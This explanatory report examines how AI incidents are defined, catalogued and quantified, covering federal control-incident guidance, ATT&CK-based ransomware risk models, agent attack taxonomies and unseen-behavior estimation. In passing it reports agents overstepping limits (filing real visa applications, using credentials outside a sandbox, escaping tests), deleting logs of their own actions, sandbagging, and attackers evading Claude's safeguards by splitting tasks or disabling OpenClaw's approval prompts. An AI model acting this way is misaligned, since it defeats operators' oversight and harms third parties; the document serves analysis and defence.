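In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The guidance's definitions avoid the question of intent almost entirely.

The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the operator's means of overseeing it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An action caused by prompt injection therefore counts as instructed and is not treated as the primary cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a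 control incident but did not become one.

These definitions separate rogue agents from hijacked and misused ones by who gave the instruction, which is usually easier to establish than what the agent was trying to achieve. The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when a rogue agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for instance if an agent makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery.

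Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies the definition to a case Anthropic disclosed. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the real site, so Hoefer considers this close to what the guidance calls a control incident.

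Hoefer concludes that a shared vocabulary is starting to form. This is true for the events themselves, since two companies can now use "control incident" and "near-miss" in the same sense. The guidance helps much less with describing what the agent did. Its ten practices cover controls, monitoring, evidence, shutdown and reporting, but none lists behaviors. Anthropic sorted its October cases into four categories of its own, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data. Another company might divide the same cases differently, and then the two companies' figures couldn't be combined.

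Severity has the same problem, because the agencies tell each organization to set up its own scoring and leave common scores to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists further plans, including updated incident response guidelines and better sharing of incident information.

ATT&CK labels may also enter the reports through CISA's form for reporting cyber incidents. CISA added ATT&CK detail to the form in November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A company whose agent broke into a network could use the labels to describe the break-in. They would be less useful for describing the visa applications, because filling in a form on a public website is not an attack technique.

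Companies also have a reason to describe incidents vaguely. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed and when engineers knew. This helps others prevent a repeat, but it could also help someone sue or prosecute the company. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. A common list of behaviors would make reports easier to compare without making companies more willing to fill them in.

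### The same act, permitted or not

Any definition based on instructions requires a record of what the operator allowed, because a command looks the same in the log whether or not the operator permitted it. An alarm that uses only the log therefore can't distinguish authorized commands from unauthorized ones, which is also a difficulty in detecting malicious insiders.

Imagine a company whose agents open password files 1,000 times a day, twice outside the scope of their task. An alarm on every opening catches both, but only 2 of its 1,000 alerts, or 0.2%, are real. Suppose the company also records which files each task requires, and a program compares each opening with that record. If the program catches both cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998, it raises about 12 alerts, of which 2 are real:

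share of alerts that are real = 2 ÷ (2 + 10) ≈ 17%

The detected behavior is the same, and all of the improvement comes from knowing what the agent was allowed to do. The federal guidance calls for part of this record by advising operators to limit each agent's access to what the task requires and to give it instructions that clearly state the scope and the rules.

The definition of a control incident includes "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones. This is reasonable, since nobody can list every forbidden action. Few operators would think to write down, for example, that an agent must not file a real visa application when the practice form fails to load. But when a policy is implicit, careful analysts may disagree about whether an incident took place.

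### Counting behavior in tests

Test organizers write the rules and decide how many times to run each task. Unlike a defender with an ATT&CK coverage map, they therefore know what the agent was allowed to do and can calculate how often it did something. The scores near 0% for Recursive Replication come from tests of this kind.

Critics can object that such figures come from staged situations. The objection applies strongly to the Loss of Control matrix, because in many of its cited tests the researchers told the agent to do what they were measuring. Such a test shows that an agent can do something, but not how often it would do it unprompted. To measure that, a tester could give the agent an ordinary task, forbid certain actions and count the runs in which it takes them anyway.

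A count like that would have its own weakness, because a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. A low rate could partly reflect caution under observation. The Loss of Control matrix has an entry for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to seem less dangerous. Researchers have induced sandbagging through prompts and training, but its author found only limited evidence that models do it spontaneously outside controlled settings.

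The escapes of summer 2026 answer part of the objection, because the agents were in tests but the victims were real. They do not show how often agents escape, because nobody knows how many escapes there were or in how many runs one was possible. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred that summer. A range that wide means that nobody was watching closely enough to count them.

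## Tactics as steps in a quantitative risk model

Researchers can also use ATT&CK's tactics as steps in a calculation of how much damage attackers might do with help from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. All nine concern misuse. In each scenario, they multiply four estimates:

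expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The tactics are used to work out the probability that an attempt succeeds.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. If the chances of completing them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

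0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15

If an AI tool raises the third chance from 0.5 to 0.8, the result becomes

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Attacks now succeed 1.6 times as often, the same factor by which the third step improved (0.8 ÷ 0.5). The first step already succeeds 90% of the time, so even a perfect tool for that step would raise the overall success rate by a factor of only 1.1. AI can therefore raise the overall rate most at the steps where attackers usually fail.

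Each number has to be the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. With the bar meaning "given", the correct formula is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

For example, an intruder who has an administrator's password is much more likely to reach other machines than the average intruder. An analyst who uses the average success rate for that step will underestimate the attack's chance of success.

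Murray and colleagues simplify the formula by asking experts to consider only the immediately preceding step. This is safe if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones, but that is not always true. In their ransomware scenario, exploring the network comes after gaining higher privileges, although an intruder with an ordinary account can often explore it too. An expert asked how likely an intruder who has explored the network is to reach other machines might picture one without higher privileges and give too low a probability.

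### Shared causes, retries and alternative routes

Multiplying averages goes most wrong when a single cause affects every step. Imagine that half of all companies are well defended, so that an attacker completes each of five steps with a chance of 0.2, and the other half are poorly defended, with a chance of 0.8 at each step. The average chance at every step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives

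0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

The true average over the two kinds of company is

½ × 0.2^5 + ½ × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.16

Simply multiplying the steps' success probabilities gives a result that is too low by a factor of five. An attacker who completes the first step has probably found a poorly defended company, so the later steps are easier than average.

The AI's ability is another shared cause, which Murray and colleagues account for by estimating every step for the same level of ability. They also keep each expert's answers together, so that a pessimist's high estimates are not mixed with an optimist's low ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, lists a more general tool, copulas, which are functions that describe how strongly uncertain quantities rise and fall together.

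Attackers can also retry a step. If each try succeeds with chance p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Three independent attempts raise the step's probability of success from 0.5 to 0.875, and that of the five-step attack from 0.15 to about 0.26. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a patched flaw defeats all of them and each failure may alert the defenders. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability covering every use of a tactic during the attack, so the experts have to account for retries themselves.

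Alternative routes raise the chance of success too. An intruder can gain higher privileges by exploiting a flaw or by stealing an administrator's credentials. If the two methods succeed independently with chances of 0.5 and 0.4 and the intruder can try both, the chance is

0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

If the attacker has time to try only one method, the chance of success is 0.5 or 0.4, depending on which one they choose. The formula for two methods applies within a single step, but some attacks skip steps. An attacker who has bought a password doesn't need an exploit, so Murray and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate scenario.

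### A ransomware attack in eleven steps

In the scenario that Murray and colleagues document in full, a group of about ten experienced criminals attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a flaw in a web application, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom.

Murray and colleagues use ATT&CK tactics as the steps in their risk model. They chose ATT&CK over the Lockheed Martin kill chain because its tactics, 14 at the time, describe both short and long attacks well. They also considered drawing every path through one typical network, but networks differ, there is little data on any particular setup, and experts would have had too many numbers to estimate. They generally include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. In this scenario they leave out Persistence, because a fast group may finish without it, and Defense Evasion, because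 the other steps already include the chance of being caught.

The modelers divide a tactic into techniques only when AI is likely to help with some more than others, the techniques are essential, and enough is known about how attackers proceed. They don't divide a tactic that almost always succeeds. In this model they divide only Impact, into encrypting the files and getting the victim to pay, because a language model might help with the negotiation.

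The table gives their estimates for attackers without useful AI. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the last column shows the product of the best guesses from the first row through that row.

| Step | Best guess | Range | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | None | 100% |
| Resource Development | 100% | None | 100% |
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
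| Execution | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | 17.9% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% | 11.6% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | 10.4% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% | 9.4% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | 8.0% |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |

These percentages are judgments informed by public statistics. For instance, the lower limit for encryption comes from a report that 58% of backups fail during recovery. For Execution, Murray and colleagues found estimates that about half of companies have advanced monitoring. They chose 50%, with a wide range, after allowing for attackers who evade the monitoring or act before anyone responds. One outside expert reviewed each scenario's estimates.

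Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers with another chain of multiplications. They start with about 700 criminal affiliates who carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and assume that 200 of them are groups of the right kind. They estimate that 40% of these groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

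They assume 200 attempts per group per year. For the damage, they estimate that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs $650,000. The total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The estimated number of attempts depends partly on an assumed success rate. One of the three calculations behind it divides about 35 known successes per group per year by a 10% success rate to get 350 attempts. The finished model uses 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate, which gives only about 13 successes per group. The model may not be wrong, because the public figures don't clearly distinguish individuals from groups, but the 35 and the 13 should at least be reconciled.

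The model also treats each step as a complete success or a complete failure. In the table, 8.0% of attempts get as far as stealing data, and 6.4% also encrypt the files. The formula therefore counts about 32 data thefts a year as failures, although a criminal can still threaten to publish the data. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that some gangs now steal data without encrypting anything.

### How benchmark results enter

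Murray and colleagues estimate the effect of AI using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. The researchers rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and measure an AI's ability by the hardest task it can solve. Experts then estimate how each number in the formula would change if attackers had an AI of that ability.

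Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for the ransomware scenario, in two rounds separated by a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five invented experts. They also had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario, and the resulting probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which simulated scenario ratings correlated only moderately with human ones, so agreement in one scenario is limited support for the other eight.

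Some of the links between benchmarks and steps are weak. Murray and colleagues use Cybench for ransom negotiation because it includes cryptography, but they concede that neither benchmark suits that step. The human experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at programming would also be good at negotiating.

To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates of steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. In the ransomware scenario, these include Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. All four succeed 58.5% of the time, so an AI that made them certain would multiply successful attacks by up to 1.7. The model leaves out this possible increase.

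### What the model estimates

Murray and colleagues draw a random value for each number from an expert's range, multiply the values, and repeat this 100,000 times. Multiplying all the upper limits would exaggerate the total, because the steps of an attack are very unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges. The table shows the results for the ransomware scenario, based on the simulated experts.

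| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, best AI of October 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| Chance of success, AI that solves every benchmark task | 1.3% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| Yearly damage, best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly damage, AI that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

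The most likely values are not comparable with the 6.4% and $102 million above, which come from multiplying single best guesses. For the AI of October 2025, the upper damage figure is about 200 times the lower one. The most likely damage only about doubles with the stronger AI, so the uncertainty is much greater than the effect the model is meant to measure. The human experts expected a much larger increase in damage from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

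The AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The decreases are partly an artifact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower than those in the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges cut off the rare, very high values and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

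They also calculate how much each tactic contributes to the change in the chance of success. Because the steps multiply, they compare logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. If AI raised the third step of the five-step example from 0.5 to 0.8 and the fourth from 0.6 to 0.7, the third step's share would be

log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) ÷ [log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + log(0.7 ÷ 0.6)] ≈ 75%

By this measure, Execution, Impact and Initial Access gained the most overall, but the pattern varied between scenarios. In some, AI appeared to make Initial Access harder.

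The AI of October 2025 is now out of date. According to *FrontierCyber*, a description of new tests by the AI security company Irregular, AI models are solving nearly everything in many established cyberattack benchmarks. The rows for an AI that solves every task are therefore probably closer to current AI. They are also the highest level of capability the risk model can represent, because a benchmark cannot distinguish between two AIs that both solve all of it.

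### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses attack stages to find where AI could save attackers the most effort. It starts with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff. The attempts covered all seven stages of the Lockheed Martin kill chain. People used AI to research known flaws, add encryption to malware, write more convincing fraudulent emails and find sensitive documents among stolen files.

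From these and other records, Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection, cross-site scripting, and attacks on previously unknown flaws. The list mixes types of flaw, such as SQL injection, with behavior, such as phishing. Murray and colleagues started from this list but had to rework it because phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack.

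Ten Google security experts estimated the working days and expenses needed to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds intrusion, without AI. They assumed that a Google specialist of average skill did the work. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

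| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

An attack's cost is the sum of its stages' costs, unlike its probability of success, which is the product of the stages' probabilities. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, because the attacker would have to pay for the other stages. In Murray and colleagues' formula, cheaper attacks would mainly increase the number of attackers and attempts.

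The averages come from only 13 attacks, so a single attack can change them a lot. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. Rodriguez and colleagues also picked attacks that did or could have done exceptional damage, so the shares may be quite different for everyday crime.

They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40%) and lowest for exploiting flaws (about 6%). It often mistyped commands or kept repeating small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

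Those results are from March 2025 and cover a much weaker generation of models. Since then, models have written a working exploit during a real intrusion, found thousands of serious bugs, and escaped from test environments to break into real organizations. Irregular now tests models on real phones, databases and networks, without planting flaws or telling the model where to look.

The method of choosing tests by the cost of each attack stage is the more lasting contribution, but the tests measured only whether the model succeeded. To calculate how much AI saves attackers, researchers would also need to know how long each stage takes with and without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to this by estimating how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks. However, AISI notes that these self-contained tasks cover only some of the skills that real attacks require.

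### What the catalog contributes, and what it lacks

Murray and colleagues use ATT&CK's shared list of steps, so a critic can dispute the 65% for Lateral Movement without rejecting the whole estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, encourages similar work by advising developers to write scenarios that specify the attacker's techniques and stages.

The list also makes it harder to forget a step, because analysts have to give a reason for each tactic they leave out. For example, Murray and colleagues assumed that the ransomware group did not need to disable security software. ATT&CK has had a separate tactic for this, Defense Impairment, since April 2026, so anyone updating the scenario would have to reconsider that assumption. Adding the step with an 80% chance of success would lower the overall probability from 6.4% to 5.1%. But if experts had already allowed for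 security software in their estimates for other steps, the new step would count it twice.

ATT&CK doesn't provide the probabilities. It records that attackers have used a technique, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attempts, which attackers seldom publish and victims may never notice. Counts such as those by Guru and colleagues show what people asked an AI to help with, but not how often it worked. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. The database would be most useful for estimating these probabilities if it included failed attacks.

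The catalog also does not show how well defenses work or how they will change. Murray and colleagues do not model defenders' responses to AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests how an analyst could include defenses. In its phishing example, the expected rise in attacks depends on how available AI tools are to attackers and how well phishing detection works.

A complete list of tactics also can't reveal a scenario that nobody has thought to model. Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios do not include a computer worm, which spreads by itself from one victim to the next. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about widely available AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing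 at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. A worm would have been hard to fit into the four-part formula, because the damage from one success depends on how many further successes it causes.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with attacks that don't happen yet. They measure the effect of AI by dividing the damage with AI by the damage without it. For these attacks, the damage without AI would be zero, so the ratio can't be calculated. They say analysts need a different method for entirely new kinds of attack.

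The catalog is even less suited to describing harm that involves no intrusion. For example, Anthropic's model filed visa applications on a real government website without breaking into anything. An analyst could still estimate how often this might happen by multiplying the number of test runs by the chance that the practice form fails to load, the chance that the model then looks for the real form, and the chance that the model submits that form. These steps come from the account of the incident rather than from ATT&CK.

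## The same incidents as flaws and as behavior

A flaw list and a behavior catalog can describe the same event, but their entries help different people. This section compares the two using three incidents, one for each way an agent does harm: misuse (GTG-1002's espionage with Claude Code), hijacking (the attack on OpenClaw through a malicious link), and going rogue (an agent in a sandbox test that uses credentials from outside the sandbox).

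### Three incidents, six entries

| Incident | Entry in a flaw list | Entry in a behavior catalog |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Server-side request forgery in a victim's web server; no CVE number published | An attacker used an agent to exploit a server, try stolen credentials and collect data |
| OpenClaw | CVE-2026-25253: versions before 2026.1.29 send a secret token to an address taken from a link | An attacker got a user to open a link, turned off the agent's approval requests and ran commands |
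| Sandbox test | Credentials within reach of a sandboxed agent; no CVE number | An agent used credentials that its task did not entitle it to use |

The flaw entry for GTG-1002 has little detail because MITRE mentions the server flaw without naming the product. If the victim bought the software, its supplier could fix the flaw for every customer, but if the victim wrote it, nobody else has anything to patch. Either way, the fix would close one route into one of about 30 targets. More people can use the behavior entry, because any company can watch for someone trying stolen credentials on one internal system after another, and an AI company can look for accounts that direct an agent to do so. According to MITRE's summary, the operators also split the attacks into separate tasks and adopted personas to get past Claude's safeguards, but none of the entry's 26 rows of techniques covers this.

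The OpenClaw flaw is a good example of a CVE entry. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) explains that OpenClaw took a server address from a link, connected to it without asking the user and sent a token to whoever ran the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. An owner can remove the flaw by updating the program, but the update doesn't prevent the other three attacks MITRE investigated. The CVE description also leaves out what the attacker did after getting the token, which was to change the agent's settings. ATLAS has an entry for that step that applies to other agents too, but owners can't use it to check whether their version leaks the token.

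The developer can fix the flaw in the sandbox case by removing the credentials or blocking the route to them. CWE has entries for poorly protected credentials, but the CVE Program does not assign IDs to flaws in products that were never public, so other developers may not hear about the mistake. As behavior, the event fits ATX-1's class Authority Boundary Violation, and the developer can respond by narrowing the agent's permissions, watching its logins or retraining the model. Neither entry shows why the agent acted as it did, and both depend on a log of what happened. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites research in which agents deleted records of their own actions, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward.

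### How the entries differ

Flaw lists grow much faster than behavior catalogs. The vulnerability database GCVE counts 2,310 CVE records from MITRE in 180 days, more than three times the number of techniques and sub-techniques in the Enterprise matrix, and MITRE is only one of the organizations that assign CVE numbers. Because catalogs grow more slowly, defenders may get no warning from them when attackers find a new variation on an old technique.

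A supplier can usually fix a flaw, but defenders can often only watch for a behavior. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) found that the ten techniques attackers used most all abuse legitimate functions of a system. ATT&CK listed no mitigation for four of them, which concern exploring a system. Harm by an AI model is also harder to fix because, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out, it is often difficult to understand why an AI system failed, while ordinary vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes. A developer who retrains a model after the sandbox incident cannot point to a corrected line of code, so they have to test whether the behavior has become rarer.

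A change of model affects the two kinds of entry differently. OpenClaw's token leak is in the software around the model, so it remains when the owner switches models and goes away when that software is updated. Behavior categories also tend to last. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) cites earlier research showing that ATT&CK techniques remain a stable description when attackers change tools. Anthropic thinks the behavior in the GTG-1002 case is probably similar across the most capable models, although it can observe only the use of Claude. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) argues that the software attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack is a more durable sign of danger than the techniques they use. How often a model does something is much less stable, so a rate measured on one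 model is a poor guide to its successor.

Behavior catalogs are also better at recording harm that results from a series of permitted steps. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records, write summaries and send email. If it summarizes the records and emails them to a stranger, every function has worked as designed, so there is no flaw to list. A behavior catalog can record the whole sequence, for example as an ATLAS case study. But someone has to recognize the sequence as harmful first, and an alarm that checks one step at a time will still miss it. GTG-1002's operators took advantage of this by giving Claude tasks that looked harmless separately.

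### Sorting attacks by cause

Another approach is to sort attacks by what makes them work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) did this for attacks on AI agents. Their November survey is separate from the February study of the same title behind ATX-1. They screened 186 sources, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks.

| Class | What makes the attack work | Attacks |
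|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent treats outside text as instructions | 57 |
| Tool and action-layer attacks | The attacker manipulates a tool or its description | 70 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | Harmful content sits in memory or documents that the agent later retrieves | 34 |
| Multi-agent attacks | One agent passes the compromise to another | 18 |
| Backdoors | A planted behavior waits for a trigger | 19 |
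| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | The attacker exploits the way the agent runs code or operates a computer | 24 |
| Skills and supply-chain attacks | A reusable add-on or software package carries the attack | 51 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | The attacker alters the agent's goals, plan or record of its task | 11 |

The survey classifies each attack under exactly one class, according to its decisive cause. For instance, if an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, the attack counts as a tool attack because it depends on manipulating the tool's interface. The survey records the attacker's goal, the point of entry, the damage and other features separately. It counts two reports as one attack if they differ only in wording, goal, damage or the model attacked, so repeating a test on a new model does not increase the number of attacks.

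Sorting by cause helps a developer choose a defense. Of the 34 attacks that poison memory or retrieved documents, 31 take effect only when the agent retrieves the content, so a check when the content first enters may miss them. The survey also found that little is known about defenses. Its sources link safeguards to attacks in 660 pairs but tested only 278 of them, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32.

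Identifying the decisive cause takes judgment. Two coders worked independently and chose the same class for 78.62% of the 159 attacks they could compare. That is good agreement, but it doesn't include their earlier disagreement about what counted as an attack. Together they listed 367 different attacks, of which only 164 (45%) were on both lists. They settled the differences by going back to the sources.

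The scheme covers only part of the three incidents. OpenClaw's poisoned skill belongs with supply-chain attacks and its hidden web instructions with prompt injection, but an ordinary software flaw caused the token leak, which fits none of the eight classes well. GTG-1002 falls outside the scheme because it used an agent to attack other people's systems, and the survey is about attacks on agents. The sandbox case is also out of scope because the survey includes only malicious attacks, not ordinary model errors.

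### Cisco's combined scheme

The American networking company Cisco tried to combine security and safety in one scheme. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorized use and similar threats, and AI safety as helping to ensure that the systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. The security part lists 19 objectives, which are attackers' goals, with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques for reaching them. For example, Direct Prompt Injection is a technique under the objective Goal Hijacking. The safety part lists 25 categories of harmful content.

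Combining the parts makes sense for an attack that involves more than one of them. In Cisco's example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time. A company with separate security and content teams might otherwise treat this as two unrelated problems. Chang and colleagues do not count procedures, because there are too many and they change too fast to make a full catalog worthwhile. Detection coverage measured against the framework would therefore have the same weakness as coverage measured against ATT&CK.

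The safety part is narrower than Cisco's definition of safety. The sandbox incident doesn't clearly fit in either part, because there was no attacker whose objective an analyst could look up, and using a password produces no harmful content. Cisco compared its framework with others on seven points and gave its own full marks on all of them. It gave ATLAS full marks on one and rated it "No" for multiple agents and tools, although that fall MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents and their tools.

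### Estimating what nobody has seen

None of these schemes shows how much it leaves out. Statisticians have a partial answer, which Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Suppose analysts have recorded 200 actions by AI agents and assigned a technique to each. Six of the techniques appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next action is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ actions observed = 6 ÷ 200 = 3%

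This works because an action picked at random from the 200 can be treated as if it were the next one. It would look new only if none of the other 199 used the same technique, which is true of six actions.

The 3% is a share of future actions. It is neither the number of missing techniques nor a measure of the harm they could do. A related formula, known as Chao1, gives a lower estimate of the number of missing techniques:

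unseen types ≈ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

If three techniques appeared exactly twice, the result is 36 ÷ 6, or six techniques absent from the 200 actions. Some of the six may already be in ATT&CK.

With only 200 actions, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. With n observations and 95% confidence, the error is at most

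1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ n)

For 200 actions the margin is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out only a true chance above 39%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 10,300 actions. The typical error is much smaller, at most about 7 points for 200 actions. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with far less bias, but Good-Turing's bias averages at most half a point here, so removing it would change little.

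The estimated chance of meeting an unseen bug is too high on average, but a single estimate is often too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 encounters, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true chance was 7.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 57% of the simulations, so a company that reports one estimate as an upper bound could easily be wrong.

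### What the estimate assumes

Good-Turing estimation assumes that observations are independent and that the mix of behavior stays the same. It also requires a count of how often each type occurred. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that a curated list with one entry per bug does not provide these counts, and neither does ATT&CK's list of techniques. Published reports do provide counts. In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, 60 of 594 techniques accounted for 66.2% of mentions. But a Good-Turing estimate based on those mentions would give the chance that the next mention in a report is of a new technique, which depends on what companies choose to publish.

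Analysts also have to label the actions consistently. If two analysts file the same unusual action under different techniques, it can count as two types seen once each, which raises the estimate. If they put everything unfamiliar into a broad category, the estimate falls, and it reaches zero when no category contains exactly one action. A reassuringly low estimate may therefore result from vague categories.

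Adaptive attackers break the assumption of a stable mix. When defenders block a common technique, attackers switch to others, and they have a reason to choose ones that nobody is watching for. A new model can change the mix overnight. Suppose the 3% is right for the old model, but half of all actions now come from a new one, for which the chance of an unseen type is 20%. The true chance is then

½ × 3% + ½ × 20% = 11.5%

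The analysts' 200 old observations contain no sign of the change.

### Böhme's work on software testing

Software testers have had the same problem of knowing when to stop when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a problem in ecology, where each input is like an animal caught in a forest and each path it takes through the program is like a species. In one test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had occurred only once, which put the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the chance was below 1 in a million.

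If the fuzzer has found no error, this figure is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one. Böhme notes that the limit applies only to inputs this fuzzer can generate and errors the testing software can recognize. In the same test, the number of paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 after almost six hours, but it then rose sharply and reached 5,392 by the end of a week. The early results were misleading about what remained because the fuzzer had been using what it found to choose new inputs.

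In 2018 Böhme found that this bias faded in long tests. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that the usual estimates are substantially too low for fuzzers that learn from their results. A tester who relies on them might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. An attacker who learns from failed attempts poses a similar problem, and is harder to model than a fuzzer whose code the tester can read.

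The estimate can also be far too high when new things arrive together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program. The number of code sections reached only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 inputs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. The paper's method instead counts the inputs that reached at least one of these sections. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In the paper's tests, this method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

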